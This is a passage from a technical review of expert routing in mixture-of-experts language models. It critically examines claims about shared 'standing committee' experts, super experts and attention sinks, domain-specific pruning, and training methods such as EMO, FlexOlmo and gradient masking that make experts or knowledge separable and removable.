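Wang, Xu and colleagues claim that a common group of experts forms without being designed. They call this group a standing committee, and looked for one in every layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They excluded shared experts, which only DeepSeek-V2-Lite has of the three.

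They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. They then selected each layer's committee as follows:

1. Record the router's weights at the last token of each question.
2. Average each expert's weight over the questions in a domain, and rank the experts by that average.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, which here means at least eight of the nine.
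4. For each of these, calculate the average rank and how much the rank varies between domains. Drop any expert that another one beats on both.

Across pairs of domains, the top-k expert sets had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87 in all three models. Two domains therefore typically shared seven or eight of the eight experts selected in OLMoE and Qwen3, and five or six of the six selected in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the layers Wang, Xu and colleagues highlight, the committees had two to five members and received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight.

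The last step in selecting a committee makes its size a poor measure of how many experts the subjects share. In OLMoE's first layer, expert 49 ranked first in all nine domains. No other expert could match its average rank, so the committee had one member. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the nine domains had the same top six experts, but only four of them made the committee. The researchers take the small, stable size of the committees as a sign of a compact core, though their selection rule would tend to produce small committees anyway.

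Membership in the group also depends on k. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on OLMoE with k = 6 instead of 8, only 39% of the original members remained, and with k = 4, 17% did. The original members had an average rank of roughly 1 to 4, so most should have stayed in the top six if the ranking were fixed.

### One token per question

The most serious weakness is that the study read the router at the last token. Prompts for multiple-choice tests commonly end with a fixed cue such as "Answer:", after which the model produces a letter. If these prompts did too, the study compared routing at the same cue, just before the same kind of output, in nine subjects. Early layers route largely by the current token and late layers partly by the next one, so both would make the subjects look alike. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick saw a similar convergence in the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b,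 but it disappeared once the model began to answer.

Studies that track routing at every token find much less sharing. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues recorded routing throughout generated answers. The domain isolation figures they report for two versions of Qwen3-30B imply an average cosine similarity between domains of 0.36 to 0.62. If the same eight experts handled nearly everything, the similarity would be close to 1.

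Load balancing is another reason for doubt. In OLMoE's last layer, the committee's 3 experts out of 64 carried 44% of the weight. OLMoE uses its experts fairly evenly on ordinary web pages, so these three cannot carry that much weight for all text. Their dominance must be specific to this kind of text or this position in it. Lasy and colleagues also found roughly proportional routing on The Pile, which suggests that subjects share experts across the whole layer rather than through a small group.

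Wang, Xu and colleagues added a test on C4 to check whether the committee depends on the multiple-choice format. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, grouped into European, Asian, Middle Eastern and other. The committees again had one to four members and carried 12% to 66% of the weight.

This only partly answers the objection. The texts have no answer cue, but the procedure still uses only the last token of each text. Many of the texts were shorter than the 512-token limit, so that token may often have been a full stop. The texts are also grouped by language rather than by subject.

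Most committee members changed between MMLU and C4. Across the 14 layers with published C4 results, the C4 committees had 28 members, and only 8 were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one match, so a few experts do rank high on both datasets. Some of the other 20 may have ranked just below the committee on MMLU, but a core that served all text should keep most of its members when the text changes from exam questions to web pages.

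### How concentrated is the routing?

A committee's share of the weight is less impressive than it sounds, because a committee with four of a token's six selected experts would carry 67% even if all six counted equally.

| Model and layer | Committee members among the k selected | Reported share of weight | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 3 | 4 of 6 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
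| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 11 | 3 of 6 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 of 6 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| OLMoE, 2 | 3 of 8 | 43.9% | 37.5% |
| OLMoE, 8 | 2 of 8 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, 16 | 3 of 8 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3, 3 | 4 of 8 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 33 | 5 of 8 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3, 46 | 3 of 8 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

Committee members therefore get somewhat more weight than the other selected experts, but in most of these layers not much more.

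Wang, Xu and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts carry the same weight and approaches 1 when a single expert in a large layer carries all of it. If one fixed set of k experts out of E shares the weight equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is

Gini = 1 − k/E

| Model | k and E | 1 − k/E | Reported Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
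| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The reported values are only 0.01 to 0.02 above this. A model that selects 8 of 128 experts has to score higher than one that selects 8 of 64, even if no selected expert dominates the others. The researchers nevertheless interpret the rise from OLMoE to Qwen3 as a sign that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few.

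The high Gini coefficients are some evidence that the domains share experts. If the nine domains had used nine separate sets of six experts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's coefficient would have been about 0.16. But the Jaccard overlap had already shown that the sets were nearly the same, so the Gini coefficient mostly repeats that result.

### Removing the committee

To test whether the committee matters, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the weights of the remaining experts. These are the results on MMLU:

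| Layer masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

In the eleven layers tested, the share of correct answers fell to between 3% and 19%, so the model depends on something these experts do.

Lost knowledge of the subjects is unlikely to explain the drop, because a model that knew nothing but still chose a letter would get 25% right. With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62% of the questions and got only about 5% of those right. Damage to the form of the answer could explain a score so far below guessing, if the scoring counted garbled replies as wrong. Masking experts that lead at the position where the model has to produce a letter might well cause such damage.

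The study doesn't systematically compare these experts with others, but another study provides part of that comparison. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed two random experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and its MMLU score went from 55.0% to 55.1%. But the router selects an average expert for only about 9% of tokens, so removing one should have little effect. A more informative control would remove experts that are just as heavily used at the last token but whose rank varies more between subjects.

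*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses stricter controls. It identifies up to 25 experts behind the answer to a particular question, then compares the effect of switching them off with that of switching off either a random set of the same size or the experts identified for a different question. If switching off the other question's experts does as much harm, the experts play a general role in answering rather than storing one fact.

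### Is one expert per token enough?

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (*MoE Lens*, 2026) report an even stronger concentration in the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts and has 2 shared ones. In each layer, they compared the hidden state after adding only the highest-weighted expert's output with the state after adding all six. The cosine similarity reached 0.95 in some layers. Using one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5% on English, French and program code.

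The similarity figure is weak evidence because both hidden states include the same residual stream. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 2), and the six experts together add (3, 0). The two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0, but the hidden states being compared, (10, 2) and (13, 0), have a similarity of 0.98.

The perplexity result is harder to dismiss. Tian and colleagues offer some support for it. They found that adding the lower-ranked experts one by one clearly improved DeepSeek-MoE's predictions in only 4 of 15 cases, compared with 17 of 21 in OLMoE. They also tested replacing either the top expert or all the other selected experts with alternatives. Replacing the top expert did more harm in seven of nine layers across three models. Both exceptions were in OLMoE, where the seven lower-ranked experts mattered more as a group. A single expert may therefore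 be nearly enough in a model whose shared experts handle much of the processing, but much less adequate in a model without them.

The router chooses the top expert separately for each token, so a model could rely on one expert at a time and still use a different one for every subject. The result therefore does not show that subjects share a core group of experts.

### Experts a model cannot do without

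Su and colleagues found indispensable experts that are common to all subjects. They call these super experts and identify them by the size of their outputs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts in the first few layers had maximum output values of 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest expert's maximum was 63.5. The same experts stood out in English, Chinese, mathematics, code, law and medicine, whether or not the developers had fine-tuned the model.

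The table gives average scores on two groups of tests. The general tests include MMLU and school mathematics, and the reasoning tests include competition mathematics and programming.

| Model | Super experts | Tests | Original | Without super experts | Without as many random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | General | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | General | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
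| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | General | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | Reasoning | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | Reasoning | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

On a set of competition problems, the damaged models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Su and colleagues trace this collapse to the way attention works, so it doesn't show that super experts hold the ability to reason.

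Each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens, and the shares must add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. Models learn to use the first token for this, which makes it an attention sink. The head attends strongly to that token but takes little information from it, so its output is small.

Super experts create the attention sink. The router gives them very high scores for the first token, and their large outputs enter the residual stream, where they mark that token for nearly all later layers. When Su and colleagues removed the three super experts from Qwen3, the first token lost around 90% or more of the attention it had received. If a head had placed 80% of its attention there, a 90% loss would leave 8%, and the other 72 percentage points would go to tokens the head should have ignored. This happens throughout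 the text, which may be why long chains of reasoning suffer most.

A further control supports the explanation. Some experts in the last layer also produce extreme outputs, but too late in the network to create a sink. Removing three of them from Qwen3 raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing the super experts raised it to 59.86.

Super experts are not a consequence of routing. Ordinary models have attention sinks too, and Su and colleagues found that removing a few weights from one feed-forward layer of one such model, Llama-3.2-1B, also led to repetitive text. In a mixture-of-experts model, whichever experts process the first token produce the sinks. Super experts are also distinct from the standing committee. None of Qwen3's three super experts appears in the committees that Wang, Xu and colleagues list for its first four layers, as one would expect if the super-expert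 study looks at the first token and the committee study at the last.

### Reasoning, grammar or upkeep?

Super experts are the best-established example of a small group of experts that all subjects rely on. They maintain the numerical conditions the network needs to function. Every subject needs them, just as it needs attention, but they reveal little about whether law and medicine share knowledge or skills.

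Wang, Xu and colleagues believe that the standing committee controls reasoning and grammar, while other experts supply specialist knowledge. They base this on a map of the words that activate each committee member in at least three domains. Words such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose" consistently activated committee members, as did "the", "a" and "in", while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts.

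The grammatical part of this is plausible. Routing depends heavily on the token, and "the" occurs in every subject, so subjects are bound to share the experts that process it. Specialist terms occur in few domains, so the experts that process them are less likely to pass a test that requires three domains. The evidence that the committee handles reasoning is much weaker. "Which" and "What" open exam questions, and an expert can respond to those words without doing any of the reasoning needed for the answer. The same problem applies to the driver experts of Hu and colleagues, which responded to "how" and "because". To test the idea, researchers could mask the committee only on the words of a written solution and compare the effect on problems that need several steps with the effect on questions that need a single fact.

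An expert that every subject uses may still do different things for each. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) examined which neurons inside shared experts mattered most for recalling different kinds of fact. The neurons for questions about capital cities and those for questions about languages typically overlapped by less than 5%. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that different domains rely on largely different neurons within the same experts. One expert can therefore hold separate knowledge for separate subjects, so counting how often subjects use the same expert will overstate how much they have in common.

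## Can the experts for one subject work on their own?

An engineer who needs a model only for mathematics might hope to keep its mathematics experts and delete the rest. Researchers have directly tested whether experts can be separated this way, some by trying it on trained models and others by changing the training so that groups of experts can work alone.

### Keeping half the experts of a finished model

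Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, cut down two large models from DeepSeek, the reasoning model R1 and the non-reasoning model V3-0324. Each has 256 routed experts per layer. Their method, EASY-EP, needs only 25 example problems from a subject. The full model answers the problems, and the method then scores every expert on the problems and answers together:

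score(i) = Σₜ gᵢ(t) × ‖Eᵢ(t)‖ × [1 − cos(h(t), h′(t))]

The first two factors are the router's weight and the length of expert i's output. Herbst and colleagues use the product of the two to measure the expert's contribution to token t. The hidden states h(t) and h′(t) are those before and after the layer adds the routed experts' outputs, so the bracket is larger for tokens that these experts change a lot. An expert with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 5 scores 0.10 on a token whose cosine is 0.9 and 0.01 on a token whose cosine is 0.99.

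Dong and colleagues kept the 128 or 64 highest-scoring experts in each layer and deleted the others, with no further training. Attention and the shared expert stayed in place. These are average scores over eight tests, which cover mathematics, programming, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer:

| Routed experts kept per layer | How the researchers chose them | R1 | V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|---|
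| 256 | All kept | 67.2 | 54.1 |
| 128 | Separately for each subject | 66.6 | 54.1 |
| 128 | One set for all subjects | 61.5 | 54.9 |
| 128 | At random | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| 64 | Separately for each subject | 45.2 | 49.2 |

When researchers removed half of each model's experts, R1's score fell by less than a point and V3-0324's did not fall, as long as they kept the right half. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports similar results for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the half chosen using mathematics problems, it scored 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 89.1% with all its experts. With the half chosen using program code, it scored 89.6% on HumanEval, compared with 93.3%.

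Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered some scores much more than others. V3-0324's score on medical licensing questions fell from 87.5% to 84.6%, but its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 48.5% to 28.0%. R1's medical score fell from 92.7% to 26.6%. Dong and colleagues suspect that heavy pruning damages a reasoning model's ability to write long answers more than its knowledge of the subject.

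### What happens to the other subjects

If the retained half were simply the best half of the model, it would do well at everything. Dong and colleagues tested this on R1 by choosing 128 experts on one subject and testing the reduced model on others:

| Experts chosen on | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Medicine | Finance | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 kept | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
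| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

Each version kept its performance on its own subject but lost a good deal on others. The losses were smaller in related subjects. For example, the version chosen on science kept much of its performance in medicine and mathematics.

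The researchers also ran the reverse test. For each of three subjects, they found the experts that ranked among the top 128 by router weight in that subject and in neither of the other two, and removed only those:

| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Specific to mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Specific to science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
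| Specific to programming | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing one subject's experts lowered that subject's score by 8 to 12 points and changed the others by about 2 points at most. This is good evidence that some of R1's experts matter to one subject and not to the other two. But R1 kept 83% to 88% of its original score in the affected subject, so most of its ability there did not depend on those experts. When Dong and colleagues used EASY-EP's scores to identify the specific experts, removing the programming ones lowered the programming score by only one point.

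### Redundant experts or separate modules?

R1's success with half its experts does not show that it contains a self-contained mathematics module. Each token uses 8 routed experts, so the remaining 128 could still form 16 sets with no experts in common. The halves chosen for two subjects can also share most of their experts.

The single set chosen for all subjects kept 91% of R1's average score and all of V3-0324's. This suggests redundancy among the experts, because half of the model would be unlikely to do so well across subjects if each one needed its own experts. The main exception was finance, where R1 fell from 82.1% to 58.0%.

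Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, found more signs of redundancy in gpt-oss-20b. When they used only English text to choose which experts to keep, the reduced model still performed well in seven languages. For a general-purpose model, varied text resembling the training data worked at least as well as text resembling the tests.

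When Dong and colleagues used ordinary web pages to choose which of R1's experts to keep, the model scored zero in mathematics and programming. Using pre-training text about mathematics gave 29.3% on the mathematics test, compared with 79.2% when they used problems with the model's own solutions. The retained experts are therefore specific to writing out solutions as well as to the subject. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity to the choice of text when they pruned neurons.

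*What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) also finds that a model retains more of its ability to write solutions when engineers prune it using problems of the same kind. The drop in multiple-choice test scores varies between models.

The result of a single pruning run can depend heavily on the text used. In one of that study's comparisons, pruning DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two general collections of text removed mostly the same experts (86% overlap), but the reduced models scored 23.0% and 41.0% on MMLU. The method also uses the text to estimate a constant output that replaces each removed expert, so the choice of experts may not explain the whole gap.

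### How EMO trains experts to work in groups

In standard training, each token chooses its experts without regard to the rest of the document. EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues trained to be modular, adds a restriction: all the tokens in a document must choose from one pool of experts. A document usually stays within one subject, so the researchers could use document boundaries instead of subject labels. In each layer, the procedure is:

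1. The router computes its usual probabilities for every token in the document.
2. It averages these probabilities over the document, and the d experts with the highest averages form the pool.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one.
4. Each token goes to its k most probable experts in the pool.

Suppose a layer has five routed experts, each token uses two, and the pool size is three. A very short document reads "The enzyme binds":

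| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "enzyme" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "binds" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The pool contains experts 1, 2 and 4. In a standard model, "The" would go to experts 4 and 5. Expert 5 is outside the pool, so "The" goes to experts 4 and 2 instead, with rescaled weights of 0.62 and 0.23. "Enzyme" and "binds" use experts 1 and 2 with or without the pool. Expert 2 now processes an ordinary function word in a text about enzymes, so it learns more of what is needed to process that text. With a pool of two, all three tokens would use experts 1 and 2.

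The router gives similar scores to similar hidden states, so its average scores for two articles about enzymes are likely to favor the same experts, although the rule doesn't require the articles to use the same pool.

Wang and colleagues picked the pool size for each document at random, between 8 experts (the number each token uses) and the full set of routed experts. An earlier version, in which every pool had 32 experts, scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all of them. With varied pool sizes, the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

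Balancing the load over only a few documents at a time spreads each document's tokens across different experts, which conflicts with the pool rule. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced the load over many documents at once, which also made training more stable.

### EMO compared with a matched standard model

EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens at a falling learning rate. They also trained a shorter pair on 130 billion tokens. These are the results with all experts available:

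| Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five tests with written answers | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO, 1 trillion tokens | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Standard, 130 billion tokens | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO, 130 billion tokens | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

EMO is slightly worse than the standard model in four of the five columns, and about one point worse on average over all five, though Wang and colleagues describe it as matching the standard model. The shorter pair shows deficits in the same four columns, so the deficits are probably not due to chance.

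The difference between EMO and the standard model is far larger when most of the experts are removed. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by their average router probability on sample questions and kept the highest-ranked. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. A loss of 15 points on MMLU would leave the standard model close to the 25% expected from guessing.

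The table gives EMO's scores at each size. It also includes a model trained the standard way for the first trillion tokens and with the pool rule only for the last 50 billion.

| Experts kept | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO, MMLU | 42.8 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 36.1 |
| Pool rule added late, MMLU | 42.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| EMO, GSM8K | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
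| Pool rule added late, GSM8K | 13.0 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 |

Less than 5% of the training therefore produced much of the effect. Routing settles early in standard models, but this result suggests that later training can still reorganize the experts considerably.

When reduced to 8 experts, the standard model answered word problems with strings of repeated numbers, while EMO wrote coherent sentences but sometimes left out a step, such as multiplying a monthly cost by twelve.

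Several checks support the result. The performance of random subsets of EMO's experts quickly fell to the level of guessing, so the choice of experts matters. A single sample prompt was enough to choose a good subset, though each prompt already contained several solved examples. EMO did about equally well when Wang and colleagues chose its experts with EASY-EP. That method improved the standard model's performance with larger subsets, but the model still did poorly with small ones.

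A subset of EMO's experts can outperform a small model trained from scratch. In the 130-billion-token training runs, subsets of 32 experts matched or beat a complete model with 32 experts. Subsets of 8 scored nearly twice as high on GSM8K as an ordinary model of the same size.

The subsets did worse than small models on the "other" categories of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which mix unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues see this as further evidence that each group of experts has particular abilities. They left these categories out of their averages, but "other" is only one of 17 categories in MMLU, so including it would have little effect on that average.

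### Groups that follow topics

To see what the groups of experts have in common, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. A language model then described the standard model's clusters as word classes, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and EMO's clusters as topics and kinds of text, such as health, US politics and film reviews.

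Part of this follows from the design, since the pool rule makes all tokens in a document use similar experts. But the rule doesn't require different documents on the same topic to use similar experts, and the clusters suggest they do.

Evidence from 20 million web documents in 24 labeled categories supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues averaged the router's probabilities for each category and compared the averages. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs of categories in the standard model and generally below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. Neither model separated the categories much in its early layers.

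If the groups are modular, engineers should be able to improve one group and return it to the model. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further as a small model, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the small model did on its own. They did not report whether the change harmed performance on other subjects, which would be the main concern for anyone updating a model this way.

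### Experts trained on labeled subjects

A more obvious way to get a mathematics expert is to train a network on mathematics. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of the ordinary model Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on mathematics, program code and Wikipedia. They then built a mixture-of-experts model whose four experts were the feed-forward layers of the three copies and the original. They averaged the copies' attention layers and other weights, and trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

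The separate copies had lost much of their earlier knowledge. The mathematics copy's score rose from 14.7% to 39.5% on GSM8K but fell from 58.5% to 37.1% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The combined model avoided most of this loss while keeping much of the gain in mathematics and programming.

However, an expert's label was not a reliable guide to how the combined model would use it. Without load balancing, the router used the mathematics expert heavily for every kind of task and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, it used the code expert most for both programming and mathematics. Sukhbaatar and colleagues did not test removing an expert from the combined model, whose averaged attention layers contain something from every subject.

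In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed a model whose owners can remove an expert at any time. They first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on public web text. For each of seven further collections, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, they then trained one new expert next to a frozen copy of the public model's feed-forward layers. They also froze the attention layers, so the text in a collection changed only its own expert and that expert's row in the router.

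Shi and colleagues trained each expert alongside the same frozen network, which taught it to work with that network and so, indirectly, with the other experts. A version with four experts scored 46.7% on average, but only 38.8% without this step. Experts trained on different subjects do not automatically work together, even when they all started from the same model.

The design guarantees that deleting the news expert removes everything the model learned from the news collection, because no other part was trained on it. When Shi and colleagues deleted that expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

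That test was not very demanding, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing without the expert, compared with 80.7 for the complete FlexOlmo. Deleting the mathematics expert would be more informative, because the public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and FlexOlmo scored 48.5.

Both projects require people to decide in advance what counts as a subject. Wang and colleagues see this as the main drawback of labeled experts, since labels can be ambiguous or hard to obtain and may not fit later applications.

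### Labels that guide the router

Labels can also influence routing without tying any expert to a fixed subject. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, added a term to the training loss that rewards different subjects for using different experts. The router's probabilities are averaged over all the text from each subject in a batch, and every pair of averages is compared:

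L = average over pairs of −log(JSD(pⱼ, pₖ) + ε)

Here pⱼ and pₖ are the averages for two subjects, JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence described earlier, and ε is a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸. If two subjects use the experts identically, the divergence is 0 and the pair adds about 18 to the loss. If they share no experts, the pair adds about 0.4. The load-balancing loss still applies, so the router has to use all the experts.

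The researchers trained models with up to 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. One version used these three categories as labels, and another used 49 topics. The version with 49 topics had better average scores at all three model sizes, which suggests that finer labels help.

One test of whether the experts had become less interchangeable was to shuffle the router's rows in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. This generally raised perplexity more in the models trained with the new loss than in the standard model.

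This shows that the experts differ more in function, but not that they divide by subject. The loss also directly rewards different routing for different subjects, so such routing is expected after training. Li and colleagues did not keep or remove a subject's experts to test whether they are separable.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer may care more about removing one subject from a model than about using one alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method for this, selective gradient masking. The models are ordinary transformers with no experts or router, so the method shows what training can separate without a mixture-of-experts design.

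They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. The training then depended on an article's label:

- For biology articles, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parts learn from the error.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the model has to make its predictions with the reserved parts switched off.
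- For all remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of performance on general topics, the resulting model was worse at biology than one that had never seen the biology articles. This can happen because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology. That knowledge spreads throughout an ordinary model, but here much of it went into the reserved weights.

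Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with removable parts reserved for Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they removed the reserved parts, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

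The biology knowledge also seems to be gone, not just suppressed. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover it, the same as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose biology knowledge was suppressed after training, using a method called RMU, needed 13 million.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Newer work applies the approach at larger scales. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small removable modules to each feed-forward layer, one for each restricted kind of data, around a core that holds general knowledge. The designers can also let a module's data update the core, which makes the model more competent in that field but makes its knowledge of the field harder to remove.

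*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a related method on models with up to 32 billion parameters, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work. The method trains removable additions to a finished model, so the results do not show whether the model's existing knowledge could be divided up.

### What separability costs

The projects compare themselves with different baselines, so their costs in general ability are not directly comparable:

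| Method | Effect on general ability | Test of separability |
|---|---|---|
| EMO | About 1 point lower on average than a matched standard model | Uses a subject's experts alone |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Average of 47.9, against 47.3 for a model whose experts began as identical copies, at similar compute | None |
| FlexOlmo, four experts | Average of 47.8, against 46.3 for joint training with the same compute and half the data, and 51.5 with twice the compute and the same data | Removes the news expert, in the version with eight |
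| Expert Divergence Learning, 49 topics | Average of 36.7, against 35.6 for a matched standard model | None |
| Selective gradient masking | Needs 5% to 6% more compute for the same general performance | Removes biology |

None of these methods ruined the model, and some improved it. FlexOlmo had the largest drop, scoring 3.7 points below a model trained jointly on the same data, but the joint model also used twice the compute. FlexOlmo also separates its experts most strictly, since each one learns without access to any other owner's data.

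### Does the training objective explain the difference?

EMO and its matched standard model have the same architecture and training data but different training rules, so the rule must be why a quarter of EMO's experts can handle a subject while a quarter of the standard model's cannot. The lack of separability in standard models therefore results at least partly from their training, and language does not require it, at least at this scale. Standard training rewards good predictions and balanced use of the experts, and a model can achieve both while spreading every subject over all of them.

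The results from DeepSeek's models complicate the contrast. V3-0324 was trained without the pool rule, but it kept most of its scores in mathematics and medicine with a quarter of its experts. It is about fifty times the size of EMO, has twice as many experts per layer, and was evaluated on different tests. Large standard models may be more separable than the one Wang and colleagues trained, or they may have more redundant experts. Training a much larger model with the pool rule would help settle this.

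It would also show whether the loss in performance stays small. EMO solves only 12% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so its results are weak evidence of how well a subset of experts would perform on problems that need long chains of reasoning.

Even in EMO, a subject's experts do not work entirely on their own. Every subset uses the full model's attention layers, embeddings and shared expert, which were all trained on every subject. Some of a biology subset's performance may therefore come from knowledge stored outside the routed experts. Freezing these common parts and training new routed experts on text without biology would show how much biology the common parts contain.

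Keeping only a subject's experts also tests something different from removing them. Suppose two groups of experts each hold all of a model's chemistry knowledge. Either group could answer chemistry questions alone, but removing one would not make the model worse at chemistry. The two tests gave different results for R1, which kept nearly all of its science score with half of its experts, but still kept five sixths of that score without the experts specific to science.

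Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off EMO's experts for gambling or adult content, or restrict access to its biomedical knowledge. They have not tested whether removing those experts would remove the knowledge, or how quickly further training would bring it back.

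## How does routing affect transfer from one subject or language to another?

If mathematics and law use different experts, training a model on mathematics should do little damage to its knowledge of law. Jacobs and colleagues proposed separate experts in 1991 for this reason. But the same separation could stop the model from applying skills it learned in mathematics, such as step-by-step argument, to law.

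Both expectations follow from how training works. Suppose a model takes one small training step on text from subject A. Its loss on subject B then changes by approximately

ΔL(B) ≈ −η Σ (∂L(A)/∂w) × (∂L(B)/∂w)

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all the weights w. Each factor is the rate at which the loss on that subject changes with the weight. If the factors for a weight are 2 and 3, the step on A also helps B. If they are 2 and −3, it harms B. If B never uses the expert that contains the weight, the second factor is 0 and the step has no effect on B through that weight.

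Using separate experts for two subjects blocks both helpful and harmful transfer between them. Counting the experts they share can show how much the subjects might affect each other through the experts, but not whether the effect would be good. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on one subject, measure how its performance on the other subject changes, and repeat this with a model in which the two share fewer experts. They would also need a control run on general text, because any further training can change performance on the other subject.

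The most direct evidence comes from languages, because researchers can translate a text and keep its content the same.

### Where languages share experts

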